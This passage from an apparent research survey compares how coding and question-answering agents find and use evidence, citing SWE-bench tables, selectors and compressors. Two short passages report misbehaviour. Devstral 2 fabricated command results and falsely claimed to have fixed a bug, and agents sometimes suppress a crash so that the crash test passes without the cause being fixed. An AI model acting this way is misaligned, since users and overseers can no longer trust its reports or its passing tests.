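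### Four models with the same agent

A second comparison ran mini-SWE-agent with different models. The number of lines read is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the average number of reading steps by the average number of lines per step. The usage drop is the share of the gold code seen during the search that is missing from the final list.

| Model | File recall | File precision | Lines read per task | Usage drop | Issues resolved (%) |
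|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.720 | 0.665 | 430 | 0.196 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.682 | 0.709 | 700 | 0.179 | 47.2 |
| Devstral 2 | 0.660 | 0.693 | 265 | 0.435 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.587 | 0.752 | 200 | 0.431 | 36.4 |

In the study, models with higher recall tended to resolve more issues. Ranking the models by file recall gives the same order as ranking them by issues resolved, with a correlation of 0.94. Precision showed the opposite pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest precision for files, functions and lines, resolved the fewest issues.

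As with the six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the link may partly reflect the agents' general ability. The comparison of five agents avoids that problem by using one model, and it shows a weaker and less certain link with recall.

The researchers say GPT-5 resolved fewer issues than Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its precision was lower. When they counted functions and classes instead of files, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.375 and Claude 0.420, which is consistent with that explanation. But Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.403) and Devstral 2 (0.422) also had higher F1 scores than GPT-5 on this measure and resolved fewer issues.

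Gemini 2.5 Pro read about 200 lines of code per task and Devstral 2 about 265, while the average gold context across the benchmark is 460 lines. Some of their failures probably came from reading too little.

### Gold code that agents saw and left out

For each task, the usage drop is:

- usage drop = 1 − (gold code in the final list) / (gold code the agent saw at any point)

If an agent sees ten gold functions and lists six of them, its usage drop is 0.4. The average usage drop ranged from 0.179 for GPT-5 to 0.435 for Devstral 2. The researchers infer that agents often find the right code but don't use it, and that this explains failures despite successful retrieval.

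The measure does show that what an agent opens and what it later names as essential can differ a lot. Devstral 2 appears to be a clear example. Its usage drop and final recall imply that it saw roughly 72% of the gold lines, about as many as GPT-5 and Claude, but its final list had only 40%. This estimate assumes that the usage drop counts lines, which the paper doesn't specify. It can't count files, because Devstral 2's final list included 66% of the gold files, which would be impossible if it had left out 43.5% of those it saw.

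The measure doesn't show whether the agent used the code. In mini-SWE-agent, the model writes the list only after signaling that it has finished, so the list can't have affected the patch. A model might read a function, learn that the bug is elsewhere, and reasonably leave the function out. It could also list a function that didn't affect its reasoning. The instruction to list only specific sections encourages short lists, and some models may follow it more strictly than others.

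The link with failure is also untested on individual tasks. The two models with the larger usage drops resolved fewer issues, but the four models compared also differ in many other ways. A more informative test would check whether the same model leaves out more gold code on the issues it fails to resolve.

Devstral 2's usage drop may also be inflated, because some of the gold code it was recorded as seeing may be code it never opened. The software recorded what an agent had seen using tags in which the agent named the code it was about to read. In one run, Devstral 2 wrote 107 commands, invented results and one of these tags in a single reply, instead of running one command and waiting. The software rejected the reply, and the model then wrote that it had fixed the bug and submitted. The researchers suspect that the model had encountered these tasks in training.

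### The same gap in security reviews

Li and colleagues found an even larger gap with newer models. Their benchmark has 111 code changes that each introduced a security vulnerability. The agent gets a change and its repository, decides whether the change is dangerous, and cites the code that supports its conclusion. The table shows the percentages of the gold code that each model viewed and cited, and the percentage of changes it judged correctly.

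| Model | Gold code viewed | Gold code cited | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1 | 36.2 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | 13.6 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7 | 32.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8 | 33.6 | 62.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3 | 12.9 | 46.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1 | 8.9 | 17.1 |

Every model cited 37 to 73 points less of the gold code than it viewed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best verdicts despite citing only 13.6% of the gold code, so citing little of it doesn't mean that a model failed to understand what it read. Across the seven models, the correlation between gold code cited and correct verdicts is 0.60, but it falls to 0.26 without Llama 4 Maverick. The verdicts are also a weak measure, because all 111 changes are dangerous and a model that flagged every change would score 100%.

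Leaving out evidence matters more in security review than in issue repair. A security reviewer has to check the agent's claim, so the citations are part of the result. In issue repair, the tests check the patch but not the agent's list of essential code.

### Using edits as evidence of use

The code an agent changes is a more direct sign of use than a list it writes afterwards. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the files that agents opened, the functions they read and the functions they edited with those in the developers' patch. They sorted failed runs by the first of these three stages at which the agent covered less than half of the right code. The remaining failed runs had edited at least half of the right functions but still produced a bad patch.

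On SWE-bench Verified, with SWE-agent or OpenHands, 60% to 69% of the failures by the five stronger models were of this last kind. For GPT-5 with SWE-agent, the figure was 68%, and the agent had opened less than half of the right files in only 7% of its failures. The 50% threshold is generous, since an agent that edits one of two necessary functions meets it. But this kind of failure was still the most common for all five models when Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%.

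In 97 failed runs, the agent wrote an edit that resembled the developers' fix and later overwrote or damaged it. In five of these, the earlier edit was identical to the fix, and all five passed the tests when the researchers restored them. A smaller set of evidence might have prevented some of these losses, but saving a good edit is a more direct remedy.

Kim and colleagues also say that agents open 8 to 12 times as many files as necessary. They count a file as necessary only if the developers changed it, which gives an average of 1.4 files per task, but a programmer usually has to read more files than that to understand a bug. Agents can also open more files because a task is hard. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that every model usually had a point beyond which opening more files was a sign of struggle, much as failed web searches run longer than successful ones.

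In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three repair systems the exact files and lines that developers had changed to fix the issues in 300 SWE-bench tasks. All three systems improved, but each still resolved fewer than half of the tasks.

Failing to find the right code is a bigger problem on other tasks. On PolyBench, which covers four programming languages, GPT-5 with SWE-agent edited the right functions in only 31% of its failures. In 41% it opened the right files but didn't read the right functions, and in 19% it missed the files. *Agent Retrieval Bench*, which covers several kinds of coding work, found that recorded agent runs missed every gold file on 27% to 35% of its samples.

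The same is true of recent models on very large changes. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to implement proposed features for which developers had changed an average of 5,500 lines across 65 files. The best agents, using Claude Opus 5, completed 14% of the 100 tasks, and a major cause of failure was not finding all the code that needed changing. When Peng and colleagues gave three agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its interfaces, success rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to at most 34%. The interface descriptions also reveal part of the design, so the gain doesn't come only from knowing which files to open.

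## Code repositories: showing the model a few whole files

An October 2026 experiment tests whether showing the model fewer, better-chosen files leads to more fixes. Unlike the comparisons of whole agents, it keeps the amount of code roughly constant and changes only which code the model sees.

Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Skip the Compressor*, took 300 recent issues from 300 Python projects. This group, at the University of Illinois, is separate from the teams behind HotpotQA and HippoCamp. In each trial, they gave a model one issue, one selection of code and one chance to write a patch, then ran the project's tests on the result. They conclude that a model fixes more issues when the prompt contains a few whole files than when it contains search results or shortened code. The choice of files matters a great deal, but the evidence that they should be few, or whole, is weaker.

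### How the selector works

The repositories in SWE-bench average about 438,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once. Yang and colleagues' selector, CQ2-CARE, uses the same model that later writes the patch:

1. A program lists the repository's file paths, favoring those that share words with the issue. The list can take up at most 16,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the issue and the list and answers the question "which files must change?" twice, independently.
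3. The program keeps the files that both answers name and drops tests and documentation. If nothing remains, it uses a third answer.
4. The model reads the issue and the chosen files, then requests up to four searches, for example for a function's definition or the places that call it.
5. The program runs these searches with grep, a standard tool that finds a fixed string in a set of files. It adds the function around each match, or a window of lines, from up to eight more files.

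The prompt then contains the chosen files in full, followed by the short spans. With GPT-5.6, prompts averaged 1.7 whole files and spans from six others, about 13,800 tokens in total. Claude Opus 5 named more files, and its prompts averaged about 27,100 tokens.

The reason for asking twice is that a model is less likely to repeat a lucky guess than a well-founded one. The searches bring in code that the fix may depend on but doesn't change.

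### The same space filled in different ways

For each issue, every other method could use a prompt no longer than the selector's. Retrievers ranked code by its similarity to the issue and filled the prompt with the top results. Compressors started from a longer prompt, built from a single answer to the "which files" question, and deleted the parts that a small model scored as least useful. LLMLingua-2 and LongLLMLingua delete individual words and symbols, while LongCodeZip deletes functions and blocks.

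Yang and colleagues later added two methods trained for code repair. SweRank, trained on past issues and their patches, ranks whole functions. SWE-Pruner (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model trained to delete lines irrelevant to a stated goal.

In the table, the "gold files" are the existing files that the developers' patch changed. The gold context in *ContextBench* is broader because it also includes code that the changed code depends on. All figures are percentages.

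| What the prompt contained | Gold files included (GPT-5.6) | Lines left unaltered (GPT-5.6) | Issues resolved, GPT-5.6 | Issues resolved, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQ2-CARE | 79.0 | 100 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| SweRank | 71.7 | 100 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-Pruner | 77.4 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| LongCodeZip | 72.2 | 96.8 | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| LongLLMLingua | 63.7 | 67.1 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| BM25, whole files | 49.8 | 100 | 34.3 | 34.0 |
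| LLMLingua-2 | 78.3 | 17.5 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| BM25, chunks | 58.3 | 100 | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Embeddings, chunks | 57.9 | 100 | 22.7 | 33.7 |
| Gold files only | 97.0 | 100 | 49.3 | 46.3 |
| No source code | 0 | – | 8.7 | 13.0 |

The selector beat the untrained retrievers by at least 9.3 points with GPT-5.6 and 12.7 with Claude. Whole-file BM25 also showed the model unaltered files, so its low score comes from picking the wrong ones.

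SweRank came within two points of the selector with both models. With GPT-5.6, the selector resolved 23 issues that SweRank missed, and SweRank resolved 21 that the selector missed. SweRank's prompts included code from about 12 files per issue, giving a file precision of 16% and an F1 of 0.24. The published F1 for the selector's own choice of files is 0.61, but it counts only the files shown whole and leaves out the six that supplied short spans, so the two scores are not comparable. Still, SweRank resolved almost as many issues as the selector despite its low F1.

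These comparisons favor each side in some ways. Every method was tested at the size that suited the selector, although on 100 issues the untrained methods also trailed at several other sizes. SweRank may have trained on other changes from the same projects.

### Missing files and altered text

Yang and colleagues illustrate the main failures with an issue in Twine, a tool for uploading Python packages. In Python, putting an f before a piece of text makes the program fill in the values in braces. A user reported that some error messages lacked the f, and the developers fixed this in the file sdist.py.

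BM25 filled its budget with the project's bug report templates, which use much the same wording as the issue, and left out sdist.py. LLMLingua-2 kept the right file but deleted some of its f's and quotation marks. The model then tried to rewrite a line that doesn't exist in the real file, and the patch failed to apply. When the prompt included the whole file, the same model wrote the correct fix. The example is unusually neat, as only 4 of the 300 issues showed this pattern and Yang and colleagues chose the shortest.

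With GPT-5.6, the three untrained retrievers showed none of the files that needed editing on 26% to 29% of the issues, compared with 3.4% for the selector. A patch has to quote the lines it replaces, so altered text in the prompt can keep it from applying. Only 70.7% of the patches written from LLMLingua-2's prompts applied to the real code, compared with 98.0% for the selector.

The compressors differed from the selector in both the files they kept and the text they altered, so two further tests with GPT-5.6 were meant to separate these effects.

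Yang and colleagues tested the effect of altered text alone by deleting 20% of the tokens in every line of the selector's own prompts. The files stayed the same, but the share of patches that applied fell to 78.7%, and the share of issues resolved fell from 43.7% to 34.0%. A second set of patches from the intact prompts again resolved 43.7%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

To test the effect of file choice, Yang and colleagues gave the compressors a better starting prompt, built from the files named in either of the selector's two answers. LongCodeZip then resolved 44.7% of the issues, up from 37.3% and slightly above the selector. They attribute the improvement to the better files, which probably explain most of it, but the new starting prompts were also shorter (16,100 tokens on average instead of 20,100), so LongCodeZip had less to delete. With the same files, LLMLingua-2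 resolved 40.7% when it had to keep or drop whole lines and 36.3% when it could delete single tokens.

These tests support the rule that once a method has found the right files, it can shorten them without much loss as long as it removes whole lines. This is a weaker rule than the paper's title suggests, and Yang and colleagues reach much the same view in their discussion.

### What the gold files leave unsolved

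GPT-5.6 still failed on 50.7% of the issues and Claude on 53.7% when given exactly the files that the developers changed. Labeled documents fixed nearly every error that strong models made in web research, but in code repair, a model that has found the right place still has to work out what is wrong and write a change that passes the tests.

Only about 7 of GPT-5.6's 152 failed patches were too badly formed to apply, and the rest applied but failed the tests. About 51 of Claude's 161 failed patches didn't apply, so its score partly reflects trouble with the patch format.

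Missing lines explain only some of the rest. On 70% of the issues, the selector's prompt for GPT-5.6 contained every existing line that the developers changed, and the model resolved 52% of these. When the prompt showed a file but left out at least one of those lines from it, GPT-5.6 resolved 28%. SweRank's prompts contained all of those lines on only 39% of the issues, yet the model resolved almost as many issues overall with them. The lines they left out were often imports or constants outside any function, which a model can often handle without seeing.

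The gold files may also not be enough evidence, since a fix can depend on code that it doesn't change. Claude resolved one more issue with the selector's prompts than with the gold files, although the selector missed some gold files. The selector's prompts were more than twice as long and included related code.

Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly with an older model, DeepSeek-V3. Given the exact lines to change and ten tries at each issue, Agentless solved 51.0% of the issues at least once. Adding related issues and functions from a graph of the repository raised that to 60.7%. Meaningless filler of the same length left it at 51.0%, and material from a different issue in the same repository gave 49.3%, so the gain came from what the extra text contained. But a longer mix of irrelevant material from two sources cut the figure to 21.0%.

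Luck also affected the results. Given the right lines but only one attempt at a patch, Agentless solved 40.3% of the issues, about 11 percentage points less than with ten attempts. A real system couldn't get the full gain from ten attempts, because it would have to pick out the correct patch without seeing the hidden tests.

GPT-5.6 resolved 8.7% of the issues and Claude 13.0% from the issue text alone, without seeing any code. The models could have memorized some of the published fixes, but GPT-5.6 resolved 10% of the oldest third of the issues and 8% of the newest third, which gives little sign of memorization.

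### Are fewer files better?

Yang and colleagues write that their selector works because it names few files, and that agreement between the two answers adds little. In each of the several variants they tested, the model still ran its searches and added short spans.

| Whole files shown | Files named | File F1 | Tokens (GPT-5.6) | Resolved, GPT-5.6 (%) | Resolved, Claude Opus 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
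| Named by both answers (CQ2-CARE) | 1.71 | 0.613 | 13,800 | 43.7 | 46.7 |
| One answer, cut to the same number | 1.69 | 0.600 | 13,300 | 42.7 | 48.3 |
| One answer, uncut | 3.40 | 0.430 | 20,100 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| Named by either answer | 2.23 | 0.596 | 16,100 | 47.7 | not run |

Requiring agreement raised F1 from 0.430 to 0.613, but cutting a single answer to the same number of files reached 0.600 and resolved about as many issues. The model lists its files in order of confidence, so keeping the top one or two gives nearly the same selection as requiring agreement.

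The file counts also suggest that agreement wasn't the only change. Two answers together should name at least as many files as one answer, but the table shows 2.23 files for the two and 3.40 for the one. The selector drops tests and documentation, and the uncut answer probably keeps them. If so, much of the rise in F1 comes from removing types of files that a simple rule can recognize.

GPT-5.6 resolved more issues when it saw more files. Its resolve rate was 4.0 points higher when it saw every file that either answer named than when it saw only the files both named, and the larger set added about 2,300 tokens. Recall of the files to change rose from 0.631 to 0.674, while F1 fell slightly. The single uncut answer had the lowest F1 in the table, but the resolve rate with it was still 2.7 points higher than with the selector. Tuning the system to maximize F1 would have led it to resolve fewer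 issues.

Claude, by contrast, resolved 11 fewer issues (3.7 points) with the uncut answer, whose prompts averaged 37,000 tokens, than with the selector. This fits the idea that extra code distracts the model, but the gap could be chance, because repeating the patch step with the same prompt changed 8.7% to 18.9% of individual outcomes in this study. The two models may also work best with different amounts of code.

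Short spans from other files appear to help a little. Without them, GPT-5.6 resolved 40.7%, a drop of 3.0 points that is just short of statistical significance. All of these prompts are much shorter than the history of a full agent run, so the experiment provides little evidence about the harm from tens of thousands of lines of leftover search results.

### Whole files or only the parts to change

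Sam-Bodden kept the gold files fixed and varied how much of them the model saw. The test covered the 70 usable SWE-bench Verified issues whose fixes touch at least two files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 19 when it saw the whole files and 25 when it saw mainly the functions that needed editing. The shorter prompts used about a quarter as many tokens as the whole-file prompts.

The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the shorter prompts had an unfair advantage because they showed the model where to look by including the parts that the developers had edited. The result still makes it hard to argue that a model needs the whole file. Showing the rest of each file as an outline of its classes and functions didn't help either, and the model resolved 23 issues that way.

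Replacing code with a description makes answers much less accurate. Sam-Bodden tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 45 questions about how certain classes behave, taken from the projects' own tests. It answered 27 correctly from the source code and 4 from a written summary, whether a small model or Claude itself had written the summary. An agent that keeps notes instead of code would presumably have to reread the code before editing it.

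### File hints inside a working agent

Yang and colleagues tested a single patch call on Python code, in which the model could not open another file or run a test. A full agent can recover from a poor start, although according to *Agent Retrieval Bench* this takes more tool calls, tokens and time. Choosing good files at the outset could therefore help an agent less.

*Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) measured it on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, using three models with downloadable weights in an agent based on mini-SWE-agent. The prompt included suggested starting files, but the agent could look elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

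| Repair model | No hint | Files predicted by Qwen4B | Files predicted by Gemma4E4B | Gold files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 43.2 | 47.8 | 45.2 | 49.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.4 | 41.2 | 43.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.4 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| All three | 44.7 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 52.4 |

Knowing the gold files raised success by 7.7 points on average, and small models' predictions gave more than half of that gain. Every repair model benefited, which is fairly good evidence that agents miss some fixes because they spend time finding files. But nearly half of the issues remained unsolved even with the gold files, much as in the one-patch experiment.

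With the gold files, 230 failures became successes and 114 successes became failures across the three models. Al Awad and Ivanov ran each condition once, so many of these changes are probably due to variation between runs.

Hints can also change what the agent tries to do. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tests agents on Linux kernel crashes. When mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro received the files that the developers had changed, the share of crashes it resolved fell from 75.0% to 69.4%, but the share of patches equivalent to the developers' fix rose from 15.3% to 17.2%. One possible reason is that an agent without the hint can more easily suppress a crash elsewhere in the code, which passes the crash test without fixing the cause.

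### Pruning code as the agent reads it

Another approach lets the agent find its own files but shortens what it reads. Wang and colleagues found that reading and searching files accounted for 76.1% of the tokens that mini-SWE-agent used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With SWE-Pruner, the agent can attach a question to each reading command, such as "How is authentication handled?" A small model scores every line against the question and returns only the lines above a threshold. If the agent asks no question, it gets the full text.

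On SWE-bench Verified, the pruner cut total tokens by 23.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 38.3% for GLM-4.6. With it, Claude resolved 360 issues instead of 353, and GLM resolved 283 instead of 277. Gains of six or seven issues are within ordinary run-to-run variation, so the token reductions are a firmer result than the improvement in success that Wang and colleagues describe.

SWE-Pruner did worse in Yang and colleagues' test, trailing the selector by 7.3 points with Claude. The only question it was given was the issue text, and the model couldn't recover the lines that were cut. An agent can give it a narrower question each time it reads a file, and can read the file again if something is missing, which probably explains much of the difference. The test also used different issues and models.

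Cruder ways of shortening the text seemed to hurt performance even inside an agent. On 50 issues, the unmodified agent resolved 62%, SWE-Pruner 64%, LLMLingua-2 54%, and a method that kept only the code most similar to the query 50%. Each issue is two percentage points, so the unmodified agent resolved six more issues than the similarity-based method.

### Search subagents

A coding agent can also hand the search to a subagent, a separate model run with its own prompt. The subagent reads widely and returns a short report, so most of what it read never enters the main agent's prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a read-only subagent called Explore that does this. In the sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyzes, 49% of Explore's tool calls were reads and 20% were searches.

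Some developers now train models specifically to search code. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* claims that its search models match the retrieval of leading coding models while taking about a tenth of the time. *CodeScout* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search with only an ordinary terminal finds code at least as well as systems with special tools. Neither claim covers how well an agent fixes bugs once it has found the code.

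Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *SHERLOC*, also tested repairs. Their search model explores the repository for up to 20 turns before the repair agent starts, then reports where the fault is, its likely cause and how to fix it. They gave these reports to five repair models, each in SWE-agent and OpenHands. Averaged over the ten combinations, success rose by 4.4 points and token use fell by 23.1%. Reports written for a different issue left success close to the baseline, so the gain came from the reports' content.

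Weaker models gained the most. Qwen3-Coder-30B in SWE-agent went from 44.7% to 54.0%. The larger Qwen3-Coder-480B stayed at 63.0% in SWE-agent, but the number of tokens it used to locate the fault fell from about 189,000 to 65,000. MiniMax-M2.5 lost four to five points in both agents.

A bad report can lower the repair agent's success rate. For Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, GPT-5.2 graded each report against the developers' patch. Success rose from 74.8% to 80.4% on issues with good reports and fell from 38.5% to 31.3% on the others. The repair agent seems to trust a wrong diagnosis much as web agents trust a wrong hint about the answer.

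Finding the right files didn't guarantee a useful report. The search model named exactly the right files for 371 issues. The repair agents resolved 82.5% of those where the reported line ranges covered all the developers' changes, and 59.9% of the rest. Part of this gap probably reflects easier bugs, since a small fix in one place is easier to both find and write. But removing the suggested solution from the reports reduced their benefit more than removing any other part, so the reports helped with the repair as well as the search.

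Splitting search from repair doesn't always save tokens. *SWE-Adept* (2026) uses one agent to locate the fault and another to fix it. With GPT-5.2, it resolved 37.8% of the issues on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, compared with 30.3% for SWE-agent. It used 864,000 tokens per issue, compared with SWE-agent's 338,000. The repair agent also explores several hypotheses about each bug, so the separate search may not account for all the extra successes.

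## Methods that choose a small set of evidence before answering

HippoCamp recommends that an agent choose a minimal, sufficient set of evidence before it answers, but none of the nine systems it tested did so. Other researchers have built similar methods for answering questions from text. These methods often cut the text given to the reader model by half or more. Their effect on accuracy is smaller, and it is harder to measure because most of the tests use small or older reader models and some compare against weak alternatives.

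### Why a ranked list makes a poor set

Most search tools score each passage separately and return the highest-scoring ones. In this example, which uses invented scores, the question is again when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the reader can receive only three passages.

| Passage | Search score | Needed fact it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* | 0.91 | Who the director is |
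| *Parasite*, a film by Bong Joon-ho, opened in 2019 | 0.88 | Who the director is |
| Bong Joon-ho accepted an award for *Parasite* | 0.86 | Who the director is |
| Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969 | 0.52 | When he was born |

The top three passages all identify the director, but none gives a birth year. The first and fourth together would answer the question with less text.

The trouble is that a passage's value depends on what else is in the prompt. Let f(S) be the number of needed facts that a set of passages S supplies. Then:

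- value of adding passage d to S = f(S with d added) − f(S)

The second passage is worth 1 on its own but adds 0 once the first is in the set, while the fourth still adds 1. A tool that gives each passage one fixed score can't represent this change in value. A longer list would eventually include the birth year, but also more near-copies and distractors.

Checking every possible set of passages isn't practical, because even 20 passages can form 2^20 subsets, or more than a million (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *OptiSet*). A real system also doesn't know in advance which facts it needs. Most methods therefore have a language model read all the candidate passages and choose a set.

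Checking off needed facts one at a time can also fail. In the *Parasite* example, a birth year helps only if it belongs to the right director. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RCER*, tested this approach on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps. One method recorded which requirements each passage met and added passages until all were covered. A model that analyzed the passages together kept all of the dataset's labeled evidence more often, regardless of the number of steps.

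### Removing passages, then adding some back

Nahid and Rafiei (2025), in *PRISM*, split the selection between two prompts that pull in opposite directions:

1. A Question Analyzer breaks the question into sub-questions.
2. A Selector reads the candidate passages and keeps only those that directly support an answer.
3. An Adder reads the same candidates, sees what the Selector kept, and restores anything the answer still needs.
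4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat up to three times, and the system merges the results.
5. An Answer Generator answers from the merged set.

The same language model is used in every role, including the reader. The main test used GPT-4o on 500 questions from each of four collections. 2WikiMultiHopQA has questions that link two Wikipedia pages, and MultiHop-RAG has questions about news articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, scored by exact match for the first three collections.

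| Questions | All passages | PRISM's selection | Gold evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 54.2 | 64.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 43.2 | 48.6 | 61.4 |
| MuSiQue | 19.8 | 31.2 | 38.8 |
| MultiHop-RAG | 44.4 | 49.2 | 57.0 |

PRISM beat the full set of passages by 5 to 11 points on all four collections and closed 30% to 60% of the gap to the gold evidence. This is the clearest result in favor of selection because the questions, and apparently the reader, stayed the same while the evidence changed. It fits the earlier finding that on-topic distractors lower accuracy.

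The low scores are a reason for some caution, since GPT-4o matched the reference answer on only 38.8% of the MuSiQue questions even when it was given only the gold evidence. Because scoring used exact match, part of the difference between the columns could also come from how the model phrased its answers.

Nahid and Rafiei also ran PRISM with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a DeepSeek model but published no full-context scores for either, so it is unknown whether the gain holds with other readers. The runs show that better evidence doesn't guarantee better answers when the reader also changes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, DeepSeek's selection had the highest recall of the three models (97.4%), but its answers had the lowest exact-match score (43.4%).

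The Adder raised recall but made the sets much larger. On MuSiQue, a single selection pass kept 2.8 passages on average, with 77% precision and 69% recall. The full loop kept 6.2 passages, with 48% precision and 83% recall, and retrieval F1 fell from 71 to 57. Nahid and Rafiei don't report how often the model answered correctly without the loop. If missing evidence hurts answer accuracy more than extra text does, the larger set was probably better, despite its lower F1.

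PRISM's Adder can restore only evidence that the search has already returned. Nahid and Rafiei criticize single-pass selection because it can't recover evidence missing from the original candidates, but PRISM's loop has the same limit. A sufficiency check that sends the agent back to search would address that problem.

### Half the text for about the same score

OptiSet also lets a model pick the set, but it first expands the question into several sub-questions to widen the pool of passages. The model selects passages from the top 20 search results for each sub-question, then selects again from the combined set using only the original question.

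Jiang and colleagues removed these steps one at a time. Each score below is the mean of exact match (here, whether the response contains the correct answer) and word overlap with the reference answer, averaged over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle (125 handwritten two-step questions).

| Version | Passages kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One selection, no expansion or refinement | 3.8 | 25.4 |
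| Expansion without refinement | 4.7 | 25.5 |
| Refinement without expansion | 2.0 | 25.6 |
| Expansion and refinement | 2.2 | 26.3 |

The full method used about 40% fewer passages than a single selection and scored less than one point higher. About three-quarters of that gain came from Bamboogle, where the full method answered three more questions correctly. On MuSiQue, by far the largest of the three sets, its score fell slightly. The reduction in text is therefore much clearer than any improvement in accuracy.

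Jiang and colleagues then trained a selector, using a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. To create training examples, they ran the method ten times per question and measured how much each set helped the reader produce the known answer:

- H = −(average log-probability that the reader gives to each token of the correct answer)
- ΔH = H with the passages − H without any passages

A negative ΔH means the passages made the correct answer more likely. The selector learned to prefer the sets with the best scores, which raised the average from 26.3 to 27.8 with 2.4 passages. Most of the gain again came from Bamboogle.

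Ordinary ranking did nearly as well as OptiSet when the reader received the top three passages, with the best trained ranker coming within 1.2 points of OptiSet's exact-match score on each of four question sets. The example with three near-copies may overstate the problem for Wikipedia, where pages repeat each other less often than on the open web. OptiSet's sets of three passages overlapped about as much as a standard ranker's.

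Jiang and colleagues did not train the reader, and they used the same one for every method. They tried different search tools and different numbers of candidates, but they leave open whether the selector would suit other readers. They compared small sets only with each other and did not report the reader's score with all 20 passages, so their results can't show how much the reader gained from having the other passages removed.

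### Training on evidence that is hard but sufficient

In *Rethinking the Reranker* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the selector learns to choose evidence that the reader finds difficult. The method, BAR-RAG, trains a selector to pick five passages from 25 search results. A fixed reader then answers the question ten times from those five. If p is the share of correct answers and c is a target share, the main reward is:

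- reward = the smaller of p/c and (1 − p)/(1 − c)

Sun and colleagues use c = 0.5. A set of passages gets a reward of 1 if it leads to five right answers out of ten, 0.2 if it leads to nine, and 0 if the answers are all right or all wrong. A second, smaller reward favors passages that the search tool scored highly.

The selector is meant to produce good practice material for the reader, so it penalizes evidence from which the reader always answers correctly. That penalty would make little sense in a selector that serves a user. In a second stage, Sun and colleagues freeze the selector and train the reader on the sets it chooses, then repeat both stages up to three times. They discard the selector when the system is in use, and the trained reader answers from the top five search results. BAR-RAG therefore gives direct evidence about training a reader to cope with imperfect search results,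 but only indirect evidence about choosing a small set before answering.

The readers were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Averaged over seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 26.9% of questions correctly with ordinary search, 31.8% after standard training on search results, and 39.1% after training with BAR-RAG. Sun and colleagues did not test a large reader, and a strong model that already handles most distractors has less to gain from this training.

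The next table shows the separate contributions of the two stages more clearly, for the same 7-billion-parameter model. NQ contains questions that people typed into Google, and PopQA contains questions about less well-known subjects.

| Version | NQ | PopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, untrained reader | 39.3 | 26.7 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
| Trained selector, untrained reader | 39.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
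| Trained reader, no selector | 42.1 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Both | 46.9 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 44.2 |

Training the reader mattered most. Adding the selector raised the average by only two points, and on HotpotQA the reader did better without it. The second row comes closest to testing selection at answer time. Sun and colleagues don't say whether that version still used the selector, but it presumably did, because otherwise the untrained reader would have matched the first row. If so, selection helped a small untrained reader on two of the three sets and made almost no difference on the third.

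A separate test with the trained reader found no such benefit. Sun and colleagues recorded which of the five passages the reader cited, then asked the question again with only those passages. Accuracy changed from 46.9% to 47.3% on NQ, from 38.8% to 38.5% on HotpotQA, and from 39.6% to 40.1% on Bamboogle. Removing the cited passages instead lowered accuracy by 24 to 27 points. The uncited passages therefore did very little harm, at least to a reader trained to ignore them, which hardly supports Sun and colleagues' description of them as often acting as noise.

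"Hard but sufficient" can also be difficult to tell from "ambiguous". In Sun and colleagues' example, the question is which retired Argentine forward was a main player for the football club Valencia, and the expected answer is Claudio López. The selector surrounds the two passages about him with passages about Mario Kempes, one of which describes Kempes as a retired Argentine forward and an icon of the club. Sun and colleagues treat Kempes as a misleading answer because he played in a different era, but the question doesn't mention an era.

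### Selection inside an agent that keeps searching

The methods described so far select from a single list of candidates, whereas the agent in *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu team behind the six-agent study) selects after every search. Each search returns ten results, and the agent first sees only a preview of each, about 60 tokens long for Wikipedia passages. It then chooses any number of them, or none, to read in full.

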